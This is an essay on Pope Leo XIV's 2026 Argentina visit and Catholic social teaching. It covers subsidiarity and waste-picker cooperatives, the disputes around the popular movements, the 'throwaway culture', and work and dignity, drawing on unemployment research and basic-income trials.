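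Leo praised workers who organise from below and do not "wait passively" for the state. This echoed Francis, who said in 2024 that if the poor do not resign themselves, the people organise and persevere. Leo went further by giving such workers a place in the Church's theory of society. In the passage Montiel quotes, he called popular movements, the popular economy and informal workers "living expressions of this active subsidiarity", and credited Francis with defending the idea.

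Pius XI gave the principle of subsidiarity its classic form in the encyclical *Quadragesimo anno* (1931), calling it an injustice for a larger body to take over what smaller ones can do. The word comes from the Latin *subsidium*, "help". Scheirer (2026) points out in *The Catholic principle guiding popes through tech upheavals* that popes have repeatedly returned to the principle when technology changed how people work.

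The principle applies easily to the *cartoneros*. A family can't run a depot alone, and a ministry doesn't know which caretakers keep the cardboard dry. Catholic writers use the term "intermediate bodies" for groups between the family and the state, such as guilds, parishes, unions and cooperatives. A waste-picker cooperative that already does useful work its members can manage is an intermediate body in the full sense, and the state owes it respect and, where necessary, help. Its members then have the same kind of standing as a chamber of commerce and are no longer a social problem for officials to solve.

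Leo directed the principle of subsidiarity at large corporations as well as the state, and El Pregonero reports that he wanted both of them to support and strengthen local communities. The state clearly violates subsidiarity when police confiscate a cart, or when a municipality closes a working cooperative and puts its members on a benefit. Corporate violations are less familiar. Suppose a large waste company wins the contract for a whole city, puts locked containers on the corners and hires a few of the collectors as sweepers. Nobody has broken a law, and the streets may be cleaner, but the collectors have lost an enterprise that they ran themselves. A state that simply didn't intervene would allow this, so defending the collectors requires public rules, such as a tender that cooperatives can win.

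Libertarians object that this gets subsidiarity backwards. They say the principle protects mutual aid that people pay for themselves, and that a movement funded by taxes is an arm of the state. They have a point about Leo's description. Potenciar Trabajo ("Strengthen Work"), the main national work-benefit programme before Javier Milei became president, had over a million recipients in 2023, and the movements organised a large share of them. The movements didn't wait passively for the state, but they did seek its money, and they blocked avenues until it paid.

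Pius XI never made independence from public money a condition of subsidiarity, a word that comes from the Latin for "help". John Paul II added a limit in *Centesimus annus* (1991), writing that when the state steps in for other bodies, it should do so as briefly as possible to avoid permanently taking over their functions. This limit applies more to an open-ended benefit than to a waste contract. Buenos Aires also pays private companies to collect ordinary rubbish, and people don't generally call their drivers dependants of the state.

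### Movements, unions, charities and parties

*Cartoneros* (waste pickers) have no employer to bargain with, so their organisations bargain mainly with governments over routes, permits, benefits and health cover. Several movements joined forces in 2019 to form UTEP, the popular-economy workers' union. It calls itself a union because its leaders want its members to count as workers with rights. It also runs nurseries and builds houses, which few unions do.

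Its secretary-general, Alejandro Gramajo, signed a call for concrete action on Leo's message a week after the speech, according to Perfil's *Movimientos populares, sindicalistas y académicos llamaron a transformar el mensaje* (2026). The unusual mix of signatories also included Cristian Jerónimo of the CGT, the country's main union confederation; Alejandro Gorodisch of the pharmacy chain Farmacity; and Gustavo Grobocopatel, who made his name in large-scale soybean farming.

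In a popular movement, the people with the problem are supposed to run the organisation, whereas a charity's donors or staff decide what to give and to whom, and the recipients have no vote. A soup kitchen can be run either way. Unlike a political party, which seeks office, a movement presses whoever holds it, and can in theory deal with a conservative mayor as readily as with a left-wing one.

A cooperative that gets most of its income from state contracts is hard to classify by any of these distinctions. Its members may march with a party, and it might close within months if the contracts ended. State funding alone doesn't make it a public agency, since the Argentine state also pays teachers' salaries in many Catholic schools, which are not government offices.

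It is more useful to ask who chooses the cooperative's leaders, whether the work is real, and whether a member can skip a rally without losing her route. The Buenos Aires contracts do fairly well on these questions. The city gets a service it would otherwise have to buy elsewhere. The largest of the cooperatives, El Amanecer de los Cartoneros, belongs to a movement whose best-known leader, Juan Grabois, has always opposed Macri's party. Its contract has lasted despite this mutual dislike, so it probably isn't a reward for loyalty. Argentina Trabaja, a national programme of 2009, did worse. Mayors set up many of its cooperatives themselves to receive federal money. These were legally cooperatives but operated as municipal work crews, and their members often had little say in anything.

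### Leaders as intermediaries

The most serious criticism of the movements is that some leaders exploit their position as intermediaries between poor people and the state. The Potenciar Trabajo programme shows how this could happen. The state paid recipients directly, giving them half the minimum wage for about four hours a day of work, training or community service, but it relied on "management units" to certify their attendance. Municipalities and provinces ran some of these units, and movements ran others. Whoever kept the attendance list could get a person suspended, and a delegate with that power could ask recipients to attend a march or hand over part of their payment. Even a delegate who meant no harm could pressure people this way, because recipients who feared losing the benefit would comply with a hint.

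Movement leaders sometimes also held government posts. Emilio Pérsico, leader of the Movimiento Evita, one of the largest groups in UTEP, ran Potenciar Trabajo from 2020 while his movement managed part of it. Open party ties are also common. The Movimiento Evita is Peronist, and Grabois, whom Francis appointed to a Vatican department, ran in the Peronist presidential primary in 2023 and won a seat in Congress in October 2025.

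Courts have established serious wrongdoing in at least one large case. Milagro Sala led Túpac Amaru, a movement in the northern province of Jujuy that built thousands of houses with public money. In January 2019 a court there sentenced her to 13 years in prison for illicit association, fraud and extortion over housing funds, and the Supreme Court upheld the conviction in December 2022. Sala and her supporters call her a political prisoner, and a United Nations working group found in 2016 that her detention was arbitrary. That finding concerned her detention before trial, so it doesn't show that the later verdict was wrong.

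Another case concerns Polo Obrero, a Trotskyist party's movement that is outside UTEP. After Milei's government opened a telephone line for complaints in December 2023, recipients reported that delegates had threatened to remove them from the programme if they didn't march or hand over money. In 2024 the federal judge Sebastián Casanello indicted the group's leader, Eduardo Belliboni, and other members in a case about the alleged threats and diversion of programme funds. An indictment means that the judge saw enough evidence to move towards a trial, but it isn't a conviction. Belliboni denied the charges, said that contributions were voluntary and called the case persecution of protesters.

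The government also lost a ruling on food aid before the same judge. It had stopped sending food to many soup kitchens, and said in 2024 that nearly half of those its inspectors looked for did not exist. The movements replied that the inspectors had used an old register, and that some kitchens had moved, closed after the pandemic or opened on other days. Both accounts could be partly true. Meanwhile, about 5,000 tonnes of food sat in state warehouses, some near its expiry date. Grabois went to court, and in May 2024 Casanello ordered the ministry to draw up a plan to distribute it.

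More broadly, the movements reply that the state gave them the attendance lists because it had nobody in those districts who could keep them. Research partly supports their side. The sociologist Javier Auyero, who studied Peronist brokers in a Buenos Aires slum for *Poor People's Politics* (2000), found that people close to a broker mostly saw someone who solved problems and cared about them, and didn't think they were selling a vote. He also found that the broker stayed powerful by controlling information and goods, and that residents further from her circle were more cynical. Milei's government replaced Potenciar Trabajo in 2024 and took certification away from the organisations, which removed the delegates' main means of pressuring recipients. It also left the monthly payment at 78,000 pesos while prices kept rising, so recipients became poorer.

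Before he went to Argentina, Leo had written in *Dilexi te*, his 2025 exhortation on love for the poor, that popular leaders are "often under suspicion or even persecuted". Cardinal Michael Czerny, who heads the Vatican department that works with the movements, thanked him for that sentence on their behalf (Czerny 2025, *Udienza con il Santo Padre Leone XIV*). The sentence fairly describes San Martín, whose members lose their carts to the police. It does not help judge Sala or Belliboni, since a leader can be both persecuted and guilty.

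Subsidiarity is a better guide because it applies inside a movement as well as outside it. A national leader is a larger body relative to a neighbourhood kitchen. If he decides who cooks, who eats and who marches, he takes over the initiative of the people below him, and by Leo's own principle they can object just as they could if a ministry did it.

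## The throwaway culture

Verónica San Martín's letter about discarded people echoed Francis, who gave the name *throwaway culture* to a way of life that treats people as waste once they are no longer useful. In Spanish it is *cultura del descarte*, from a verb card players use for discarding an unwanted card. The Italian word *scarto* also means a factory reject.

### Where the idea comes from

The main text on the throwaway culture is paragraph 53 of *Evangelii gaudium* (2013), the exhortation in which Francis laid out the programme of his papacy. He asked why an old homeless person's death from exposure is not news when a two-point fall in the stock market is. He wrote that human beings now count as consumer goods, to be used and then thrown away, and that this goes beyond exploitation and oppression. Exploited workers are still part of society, though at the bottom of it, but he wrote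 that the excluded no longer are, and called them "the outcast, the 'leftovers'".

Much of that paragraph comes from the conclusions of the Latin American bishops' 2007 meeting at Aparecida, Brazil. The future Pope Francis chaired the committee that drafted them. The bishops wrote that the excluded are not *simply* exploited but surplus and disposable. Six years later Francis dropped "simply". The bishops' wording is safer because the same person can be both exploited and surplus. For example, a farm may underpay a fruit picker in February and have no use for him by May.

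Economists and sociologists had described these people long before Francis did. Marx thought the unemployed were useful to employers as a "reserve army" that kept wages down. The Argentine sociologist José Nun argued in 1969 that many poor Latin Americans did not serve even that purpose, because modern firms would never hire them. The Cambridge economist Joan Robinson had remarked in 1962 that being exploited by capitalists is much less miserable than not being exploited at all. Francis added a judgement on how everyone else treats people nobody hires. He called that treatment a culture, meaning a habit so widespread that people can be discarded without anyone intending it.

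Francis also applied the phrase beyond the labour market. In *Laudato si'* (2015) he linked throwing away people with throwing away things. In *Fratelli tutti* (2020) he listed among those thrown away the poor and disabled, the unborn, who are "not yet useful", and the old, who are "no longer needed". The idea is awkward for both sides of Argentine politics. President Milei attacked both abortion and social justice in the same Davos speech, so he accepts Francis's inclusion of the unborn, which many of Francis's admirers on the left reject.

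Leo adopted the idea early in his papacy, writing in *Dilexi te*, which Francis had begun to draft, of a culture that discards people without noticing. When he met the popular movements that October, he told them that exclusion is the new face of social injustice and credited Francis with denouncing it as a throwaway culture.

### Exploited, excluded, discarded

Francis often ran the three words together, but they describe different conditions:

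- An *exploited* person does work that somebody needs and gets less than a fair return for it. A seamstress who sews for a clothing brand at a few pesos a piece is an example.
- An *excluded* person has no work that anybody needs, and with the job usually loses other ways of taking part in society, such as a union, a pension fund or daily company.
- A *discarded* person is excluded, and other people also treat him as waste. They move him out of sight, stop asking what he wants, and don't count his suffering as a cost.

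Exploitation and exclusion differ partly in how much power they leave people. If the seamstresses stop sewing, the brand has nothing to sell, so they have something to bargain with. People without jobs can't strike. That is a large part of why unemployed Argentines, who had no production to stop, began blocking roads in the 1990s.

The difference between exclusion and discarding is how other people behave. A man who has been out of work for three years may still have a decent benefit, a doctor, and neighbours who would notice if he died. He is excluded from the labour market, but nobody has discarded him. A few changes would be enough for him to be discarded, even if his income stayed the same. For example, staff at his clinic could lose his file and not look for it.

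The three conditions can overlap, which the definitions above don't allow for. The *cartoneros* in San Martín's cooperative are useful and treated as waste at the same time. It is better to ask separately whether anyone needs a person's work and whether others still treat that person as someone who counts. Both questions are needed to understand Francis's own paragraph, since he wrote that people are used first and thrown away afterwards.

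### What Leo said in Buenos Aires

According to a summary in Famiglia Cristiana, Leo XIV said no to the throwaway culture when he met the movements in Argentina. The phrase was probably the magazine's. It does not appear in his opening passages on exploitation and human dignity, where one would most expect it, or in the ten extracts on unemployment, the popular movements and AI that Pokorowski (2026) chose for *Las diez frases mas fuertes del discurso del Papa León XIV*.

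Others, including San Martín and Archbishop García Cuerva, used this language in front of the pope. García Cuerva spoke of the throwaway culture in a welcome that also dealt with poverty, addiction, loneliness and lack of work, according to La Nueva's *Ante León XIV, Jorge García Cuerva habló de la "cultura del descarte"* (2026). A journalist summing up the visit could easily have attributed the phrase to the pope.

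Leo comes close to the idea of a throwaway culture twice in his speech at the university. He speaks of workers valued only for their efficiency, and he says that to deprive people of work is to cancel their capacity to contribute to society and plunge them into "social exclusion". In the Spanish text, printed in Perfil's *El discurso completo del Papa ante empresarios* (2026), the remark about efficiency follows the sentence on exploitation and the rule of a few with no stated link. The Vatican's Italian version adds *così* ("thus"), which makes valuing workers this way a result of that rule.

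Leo described exploitation and exclusion but left out the harshest of the three conditions. His passage on efficiency is about people who have jobs, and in it he used the word "exploitation", which Francis had found inadequate for the excluded. His choice suits an audience in which many people employed or represented workers.

He came nearest to Francis's idea elsewhere that day, at the Pequeño Cottolengo Don Orione, a Catholic home for people with disabilities in Claypole, south of the capital. He told the residents that their lives were a blessing and not a burden, according to Winfield and colleagues' Associated Press report *Pope draws 2.5 million to Mass in Argentina*. The reporters read the visit as a symbolic rebuke of Milei's austerity, with some reason. In August 2025 Milei vetoed a law increasing funding for disability services, arguing that the state could not afford it, and Congress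 overrode him the following month.

In rejecting the word "burden," Leo also rejected weighing what people contribute against what their care costs. Many of the residents will never do paid work, so a society that valued people only for their efficiency would have no reason to look after them. Their situation is the clearest case for Francis's idea of a throwaway culture, because exploitation can't explain the neglect they might face.

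A resident of the Claypole home may be much loved, and so not discarded, but still be excluded by living apart from everyone else. Disability-rights campaigners object to large residential institutions for this reason, however kind the staff. The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which has constitutional rank in Argentina, recognises a right to live in the community. Leo's visit did not settle the argument over such homes, and closing them without funding alternatives would leave many residents worse off.

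La Nación's *El Papa reivindicó a Angelelli* (2026) reports that at the cathedral that evening, Leo asked the bishops to look after the poor, the unemployed and the old with "closeness and works". These groups are nearly the same as those on Francis's list.

### Three hard cases

A delivery rider in Buenos Aires might work for an app that assigns his orders, sets his pay and ranks him against other riders. He isn't excluded, because the company needs someone to carry the food. If the pay is poor and he has to cover the cost of the bicycle and any accidents, he is exploited. But if his rating falls after a week of illness and the software closes his account, he has nobody to explain this to, and the company can replace him with one of the hundred other riders waiting. Although nobody decided to be cruel, this is very close to what Francis meant by using people and throwing them away.

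Leo has criticised this kind of arrangement in general terms. On 16 September 2026 he warned against getting used to letting algorithms make decisions that belong only to human conscience, according to ABC Color's *León XIV advierte del riesgo de delegar en la IA decisiones* (2026). The European Union's 2024 directive on platform work has a rule that fits the rider's case, requiring a human being to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. The rule wouldn't raise his pay, and he could still be exploited for years, but someone at the company would have to consider his situation before closing his account.

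Suppose an insurance clerk types claims into a database until software takes over the task. Her company trains her for six months on full salary, then moves her to a job dealing with customers. The company has eliminated her old task but kept her employed. If this counted as throwaway culture, so would every change of trade by a lift operator or telegraphist, and the phrase would lose its force. Leo doesn't seem to want the phrase used that broadly. El Día's *León XIV frente a la inteligencia artificial* describes him as asking for technological change that puts employment, training and dignity first.

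If the company instead dismissed her and paid for a course that led to no job, she would be excluded even though she had completed the training. Retraining alone therefore can't show whether she has been excluded, which also depends on her situation a year later.

The *older worker* is the hardest of the three cases. A factory installs new machines and sends a man of 58 home on full pay until his pension starts. He isn't poor or underpaid, but the company has told him that it would rather pay him to stay away. In a 2021 message to a meeting of business people in Argentina, Francis said that those without work feel that something is missing, because work "anoints with dignity" (Exaudi, *Pope Francis*, 2021). On that view, full pay replaces the man's wage but little else that his work gave him.

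But in June 2017 Francis told the Italian union confederation CISL that a society is foolish if it makes old people work too long while a whole generation of the young has no work. He also praised rest after a working life. So an early pension can't be wrong in itself. Whether it is wrong depends a great deal on whether the man wanted to go. If he asked for the deal and now coaches a children's football team, it would be condescending to call him discarded. If he wanted to stay, and the company picked him because of his age, he has a real complaint, because he has been excluded from one thing that mattered to him. But "discarded" still seems too strong for someone with a full salary and a place in his family and neighbourhood.

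### Cause and remedy

An economist might accept all of this and still find the phrase useless, because it describes a bad result without identifying the cause. People can lose their place in the economy because a machine takes over their task, a recession closes their firm, or a currency crisis wipes out the firm's credit. Each of these needs a different remedy, and the word "culture" doesn't distinguish between them.

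Worse, the phrase may point to the wrong cure. The economists Assar Lindbeck and Dennis Snower argued in the 1980s that workers with secure jobs can keep others out by bargaining for wages and dismissal costs that discourage firms from hiring. If that explains much of Argentina's informal work, as many supporters of Milei believe, then some of the rules meant to prevent people from being thrown away shut them out of formal jobs. The claim that the throwaway culture is spreading is also doubtful globally. The World Bank estimates that the share of people in extreme poverty fell from more than a third in 1990 to about a tenth in 2019. Many of them escaped by taking hard, badly paid factory jobs, which fits Robinson's point.

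Defenders answer that both popes do name a cause. Francis blamed the worship of money as well as unregulated markets. Prieto Femenía (2026), in *Papst León XIV in Argentinien*, argues that Leo's line about the economy serving the person exposes a "fetishistic" inversion, in which means become ends. In Buenos Aires, Leo also warned against greed, quoting Francis's description of it as a disease of the heart.

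Some of these answers explain more than others. Greed is about as old as trade, so it can't explain why unemployment in Argentina soared in 2001 and fell a few years later. The inversion of means and ends describes the throwaway culture well but mostly restates it. Leo's remark about the rule of a few is more promising because it can be checked. If he is right, workers should fare worse where a few employers dominate, and economists who study employers' market power do often find lower wages in such places. That evidence supports him on exploitation but is less relevant to people whom no employer wants.

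The defence is stronger on remedies. In *Evangelii gaudium* itself, Francis asked for specific programmes to create jobs and distribute income better, and said that the Church has no monopoly on solutions. Leo has been fairly concrete too. In *Dilexi te* he wrote that the most important way to help a poor person is to get him a good job, a line that Abel (2026) quotes in *Definiciones de León XIV sobre el trabajo, la justicia social*. In August 2026 he called for laws to stop technological efficiency from overriding workers' dignity, according to Redes Cristianas' *León XIV reclama leyes que impidan subordinar la dignidad de los trabajadores*. The next month he backed an international agenda on automation that covers jobs, care work and young people, as Perfil's *El papa León XIV apoyó seis iniciativas para afrontar el impacto* (2026) reports. But none of these remedies follows from the phrase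 "throwaway culture". Someone who believed that Argentina's labour laws cause exclusion could denounce that culture as sincerely as Francis did and propose repealing those laws.

The phrase "throwaway culture" is much more useful for judging a single decision than a whole economy. A manager about to close the rider's account, or an official about to cut a home's budget, can ask whether anyone will still be responsible for the person afterwards, and can answer without a theory of unemployment.

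## Work, income and human dignity

A factory worker whose company sends him home at 58 on full pay loses no income, so any complaint he has must be about something else the job gave him. In Buenos Aires, Leo said that taking away a person's work not only denies them an income but also gravely wounds their dignity, cancels their capacity to contribute to society and leads to exclusion. Several Argentine newsrooms led with this sentence, usually shortened. El Sol's *Privar a una persona de trabajo es herir gravemente su dignidad* (2026) and El Litoral's *El Papa León XIV habló sobre el trabajo en la UCA* (2026) highlighted the wound to dignity, while Lapalma's *León XIV y su frase por el desempleo* (2026) also included exclusion.

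Leo's remark about income has the largest consequences for policy. If he is correct that people who lose their jobs lose more than money, even a generous benefit leaves some of the harm in place.

### From creation to the job

Leo took most of his reasoning from John Paul II's 1981 encyclical *Laborem Exercens*. John Paul began with the Book of Genesis, where God makes human beings in his own image and tells them to subdue the earth. He read this as a call to work. In his view, people who farm, build or teach share in God's work by continuing creation.

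John Paul then distinguished the *objective* side of work, the product and the tools, from the *subjective* side, the person who does it, which he thought matters more. In the ancient world free men left manual labour to slaves because they thought it beneath them, and John Paul answered that Jesus spent most of his life at a carpenter's bench. Some jobs are still worth more than others by their results, and a hospital may pay a surgeon more than a porter. But work is "for man", he wrote, and not man "for work". In the text of the speech printed by Perfil, Leo likewise said that work is done by a person, who brings all of his or her potential to it, and that it should tend towards that person's full development.

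John Paul II called work good even though it is hard, because workers change themselves as well as their materials and each becomes "more a human being". They also support their families and add to what their country passes on to later generations. Someone shut out of work therefore loses a way to develop, to support a family and to contribute. Leo concludes that money can make up for the lost wage but not obviously for the other losses.

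John Paul didn't claim that all work has these effects. He mentioned forced labour in concentration camps and the many ways of exploiting workers, so his argument gives no reason to prefer a degrading job to unemployment.

The argument from creation to paid jobs also has a gap. John Paul II defined work as any human activity, manual or intellectual, whatever its circumstances. By this definition, an unemployed man who builds a wall, raises a daughter or runs a football team is working. The argument must therefore also assume that most adults can do much of their work, with tools, colleagues and some recognition, only if an employer or a customer pays for it. That is probably true in Argentina today, but it depends on how economies are organised, which could change, and it doesn't follow from Genesis.

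### Wounding what nobody can lose

Leo's encyclical *Magnifica humanitas* seems to conflict with his speech. In it he wrote that dignity "is neither acquired nor earned". He linked the ideology that people must justify their worth to efficiency and output, and called it "particularly insidious". An essay on the encyclical at the American site Catholic Stand treats these passages as central. If people do not earn dignity by working, it is hard to see how they could lose it by being unemployed.

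*Dignitas infinita*, a 2024 declaration from the Vatican's doctrinal office, uses "ontological dignity" for the inherent worth that nothing can take away. "Social dignity" concerns the conditions people live in, and "existential dignity" concerns whether they can experience their own lives as worth living. A family in a slum without water has full ontological dignity but lives in conditions unworthy of it. Leo's sentence is consistent with his encyclical if he meant that losing a job damages someone's social and existential dignity. The distinction also helps explain John Paul's odd remark that work expresses a person's dignity and "increases it", since nothing could increase ontological dignity.

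To "wound" dignity could also mean to violate it without reducing it, as a torturer does to his victim. But a violation needs someone to commit it, and many job losses have no culprit. Leo's verb, "deprive", suits a company that sacks a woman because she is pregnant much better than it suits a bakery that closes because its customers moved away. Nobody has shown the baker disrespect, though other people may still have a duty to help him.

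Critics of the work ethic think this way of talking is itself harmful. In his 1932 essay *In Praise of Idleness*, Bertrand Russell argued that people who lived off the labour of others had taught workers to think of work as a virtue, and that four hours a day would now be enough. Kathi Weeks argued in *The Problem with Work* (2011) that societies make a paid job the normal route to income, rights and respect, and then treat that arrangement as part of human nature. On her view, a pope who tells unemployed people that their dignity has been gravely wounded risks confirming their neighbours' low opinion of them.

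Leo can reply that he was accusing those who take work away, and that six months earlier he had condemned in his encyclical the idea that people must earn their worth. This is a fair defence of his intentions, but unemployed people also read the headlines, which did not mention the encyclical.

### Carers, children and retired people

The idea that people share in creation through work raises the question of whether those who don't work are missing something. John Paul's definition of unemployment as the lack of work "for those who are capable of it" partly answers this. A child or a frail woman of ninety isn't unemployed, so nobody has deprived either of anything. He also defended a right to pensions, holidays and a weekly day of rest, because he thought people should imitate God in resting as well as in working. The German Catholic philosopher Josef Pieper had gone further in *Leisure,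 the Basis of Culture* (1948). He feared a world of "total work" in which people rest only to work again, and he held that worship and contemplation don't have to be useful to be justified.

Carers are a simpler case because they do work. John Paul fully counted care as work, including that of women who carry the daily burden of a home and children, sometimes without proper recognition even from their own families, and in Buenos Aires Leo praised unpaid care. But John Paul assigned most care to women. He wanted society to support mothers at home with grants matched to the number of their dependants, and he did not propose the same for fathers. He also thought it wrong for a mother to have to leave these tasks for a paid job when that conflicted with her primary mission.

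Weeks also objects to this kind of recognition. She argues that people who win respect for care by calling it work have conceded that respect belongs to workers. Leo was open to the same criticism during his visit. In the passage La Nación printed, he spoke kindly of older people who had contributed for years to building society, but this gives no reason to honour an old man who never held a job.

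John Paul has a good answer to Weeks's criticism, which reverses his order of explanation. He held that work gets its value from the person who does it, so a mother deserves respect whether or not anyone classes what she does as work. He applied the principle to disabled people, writing that it would be unworthy of humanity to admit only the "fully functional" to the life of the community. Even so, he hoped that suitable jobs would let them feel "useful". The argument from work adds nothing for residents of the home in Claypole who will never have a job, and their claim on others rests entirely on their being persons.

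Leo's claim is therefore narrower than it sounds. It applies to people who can work and want to, and who can't get in.

### What unemployment does to people

Research can partly answer whether such people lose more than money. In 1931 and 1932 Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village where the textile mill had closed and left most families without a wage. The villagers did less than before, although they had more free time. They borrowed about half as many library books, even though the library had stopped charging. The researchers timed people walking down the main street and found that the men walked more slowly than the women, who still had households to run. Jahoda later argued that besides pay, a job gives people a structure for the day, contact beyond the family, a shared purpose, a status and regular activity. But Marienthal's families were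 also very poor, so it is hard to tell how much of the change in the villagers' behaviour came from losing work and how much from losing money.

Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann (1998) tried to separate the effect of losing work from the effect of losing income. They used a survey that questioned the same West German men every year from 1984 to 1989, and compared each man's answers in years with and without a job. They could therefore rule out the explanation that naturally gloomy men lose their jobs more often. Life satisfaction fell sharply when men became unemployed, and lost income accounted for only a small part of the fall.

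Karsten Paul and Klaus Moser (2009) pooled some 300 studies and found psychological problems in about 34% of unemployed people, compared with 16% of people with jobs. The difference was larger in countries with weak unemployment benefits, so money matters as well.

The most direct test comes from the Rohingya refugee camps in Bangladesh, where most people have no legal way to earn a living. Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 745 refugees to three groups. For eight weeks, one group did simple paid survey work, another received about the same money without working, and a comparison group got neither. The refugees who worked gained clearly more in mental well-being than those who received only the money. About two-thirds of the workers then said they would be willing to continue without pay. This strongly supports Leo, but a camp offers very little else to do, and people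 without work might miss it less in a town with clubs, parks and a library.

A study of Germans who went straight from unemployment into retirement also supports his critics. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb (2014) found that these people's life satisfaction rose substantially, although they still had no job. People who retired from a job reported hardly any change. If unemployed people suffered mainly because they missed the activity of working, being called "retired" instead of "unemployed" shouldn't have helped them much. It more likely helped because they no longer felt they were failing to do what others expected of them.

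Leo is right that unemployment usually harms people beyond the loss of income, at least where adults are expected to have jobs. The research gives less support to his explanation of why. Much of the harm seems to come from this expectation, as Weeks would predict, and that part would shrink if the expectation weakened. Leo could fairly answer that he was talking about "social exclusion", and that people who are unemployed now can't wait for social norms to change.

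People may also need only a small amount of work. Daiga Kamerāde and colleagues (2019) analysed a British survey of about 71,000 people and found that working eight hours a week or less brought most of the mental health benefit of employment.

### Trials of a basic income

A basic income is a regular payment to everybody, with no means test and no duty to work. Researchers have run several trials of something close to it. Kela, the Finnish social insurance agency, ran one for the government. The research group OpenResearch ran another in two American states, partly with money from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The charity GiveDirectly is paying for a very long trial in Kenya, and the Berlin association Mein Grundeinkommen ran one in Germany with economists from the research institute DIW.

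| Trial | Sample and payment | Effect on work | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, 2017–2018 | 2,000 unemployed people aged 25–58, picked at random, got €560 a month; Kela compared them with others on the same benefits | About six more days of work in a year | Life satisfaction of 7.3 out of 10, against 6.8 |
| Illinois and Texas, 2020–2023 | 1,000 people aged 21–40 on low incomes got $1,000 a month; 2,000 others got $50 | About 1.3 fewer hours a week, in the first results | Less stress and distress in the first year, but not after that |
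| Kenya, since 2018 | Adults in 124 villages got about 75 US cents a day, for two years or for twelve; 71 villages got a lump sum and 100 got nothing | No overall fall in the first results, but a move from wage labour to self-employment | More small businesses, with higher revenues |
| Germany, 2021–2024 | 122 people aged 21–40 who lived alone got €1,200 a month; about 1,580 others got no payment | No fall; both groups averaged about 40 hours a week | Higher life satisfaction and better mental health |

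The Finnish figures on well-being are uncertain because fewer than a third of the people Kela contacted answered the survey. The government also tightened the rules for jobseekers halfway through the trial, which makes the basic income's effect on work harder to isolate. The German group was small and included no parents. The American trial was larger and more carefully controlled, and its results were the least encouraging for supporters of a basic income.

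Together, the trials are evidence against the fear that people with a modest guaranteed income will stop working. But they are little help in judging whether income can replace a job, because most recipients who wanted a job could keep theirs or look for one. Testing that would require paying people well in a place that had permanently lost its jobs. The closest test is the experiment in the refugee camps, where money alone helped people much less than work did.

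In Catholic teaching, John Paul II wrote both that governments must act against unemployment and that unemployed people and their families have a right to subsistence, which he derived from the universal destination of goods. He set one limit by quoting Saint Paul: "If any one will not work, let him not eat." That rule concerns people who refuse to work, so benefits for people who can't find a job comply with it, but a basic income also goes to people who don't look for one.

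The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs defends paying even people who choose not to work, such as a surfer who spends his days on the beach at Malibu. He argues that good jobs are scarce and partly a matter of luck, so people who hold them have taken more than their share of a common resource. The surfer has left his share to others and may ask for something in return. John Paul would have rejected the surfer's way of life, but he held a premise quite close to the one Van Parijs starts from.

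### Francis and the universal wage

Francis first proposed something of this kind to the popular movements in a letter at Easter 2020, when lockdowns had stopped street vendors, recyclers and other informal workers from earning. He suggested it might be time for a "universal basic wage" to "acknowledge and dignify the noble, essential tasks you carry out". He argued for it as pay for people who already worked, rather than as a response to automation, so the idea fitted easily with Church teaching on labour.

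In his book *Let Us Dream*, published that December, he went further and recommended exploring an unconditional payment to all citizens. He thought it would let people refuse jobs that trap them in poverty and help them move between jobs as technology changed the labour market. In the video message of October 2021 he again asked for a basic income or wage, so that everyone could afford necessities. Governments would fund it through taxes that did not crush the middle class. He also proposed a shorter working day, so that more people could have jobs. Kamerāde's findings, if they hold elsewhere, suggest that a shorter day would protect the benefits of work besides pay better than a basic income would.

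Francis made the link to AI in September 2024, when he reminded the movements of what he called their own proposal, a universal basic wage, so that "in times of automation and artificial intelligence", and of informal and insecure work, nobody would go without basic goods. He called this both compassion and "strict justice". He reasoned that every fortune depends on the work of many people over generations, on public spending on science and infrastructure, and even on the humblest mother who brought up the children of an employer's workers. Since everybody's ancestors helped to produce the wealth, everybody should receive some of it. Unlike the argument in his 2020 letter, this one doesn't depend on what the recipient does all day, so it would also cover someone who surfs instead of working.

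In 2017 Francis told steelworkers in Genoa that the goal was not "income for all" but "work for all", and he rejected a future in which technology leaves a third or half of workers living on a state cheque. *Laudato si'* had called financial help for the poor a provisional solution. In 2024, however, he cited technology as a reason to make such payments. The two positions are compatible if the payment is a minimum income for people who work or are looking for work, which is probably what he intended. But he never explained how, if the jobs did disappear, this minimum would differ from the state cheque he had rejected.

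In 2022, allies of Juan Grabois introduced the movements' own proposal, a bill for a universal basic wage, in the Argentine Congress. Despite its name, it would have covered only working-age adults who had no formal job or earned very little, paying them roughly the price of one person's basic food. Congress never passed it.

### Leo's position

Leo does not appear to have endorsed a universal basic income or wage. In Buenos Aires he asked instead for full employment and, as El Pregonero reports, greater protection of employment. He had a natural opportunity to support the universal wage, since his audience included people who had campaigned for it and he praised their movements warmly.

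The omission fits what Leo wrote in *Dilexi te*. Abel quotes his line that the most important help for a poor person is a good job. In the same passage, Leo cites Francis's view that being without work means far more than lacking an income. Leo then goes on to defend almsgiving for people who can't get a job. Of Francis's two positions, Leo has so far repeated the one from Genoa.

Leo has not ruled out an income for people outside the formal labour market. Lejtman reports that he also asked for them to be protected, which could include an income. John Paul II taught that there is a duty to support unemployed families, and that teaching binds Leo in any case.

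Catholic Stand's essay instead argues that Leo's encyclical defends the worker's place in a system of paid employment without imagining what work would be if that system no longer needed most people. The essay calls for an account of work as vocation, care, stewardship and worship that would still hold if people no longer earned wages. Leo's praise of housework and unpaid care in Buenos Aires partly provides such an account, but he still asked for a jobs policy.

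If there are enough jobs, the criticism makes little practical difference, and the evidence on unemployment strongly supports Leo's preference for work over cheques. If there aren't, he would need to explain how a woman with an adequate income and no prospect of a job can still take part in creation. John Paul's broad definition of work gives him most of an answer, since it covers whatever she does for her children, neighbours or parish. To use that definition, he would have to stop treating the loss of a paid job as the loss of work.

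## The warning about AI and automation

In Buenos Aires, Leo warned briefly that AI and deregulated automation can put "so many jobs" at risk and threaten human development, according to El Pregonero. He added that technology must always be subordinate to ethics, and that an algorithm cannot replace human discernment or the "intrinsic value" of a worker's presence and effort.

The warning about jobs is a forecast that events could prove wrong, while the statements about ethics and human discernment are moral claims that employment figures cannot settle. People can accept one without the other. For example, an economist who expects AI to create as many jobs as it destroys may still think that no machine should decide who loses a disability pension. An engineer may expect most jobs to vanish and see nothing wrong with that, provided everyone has an income.

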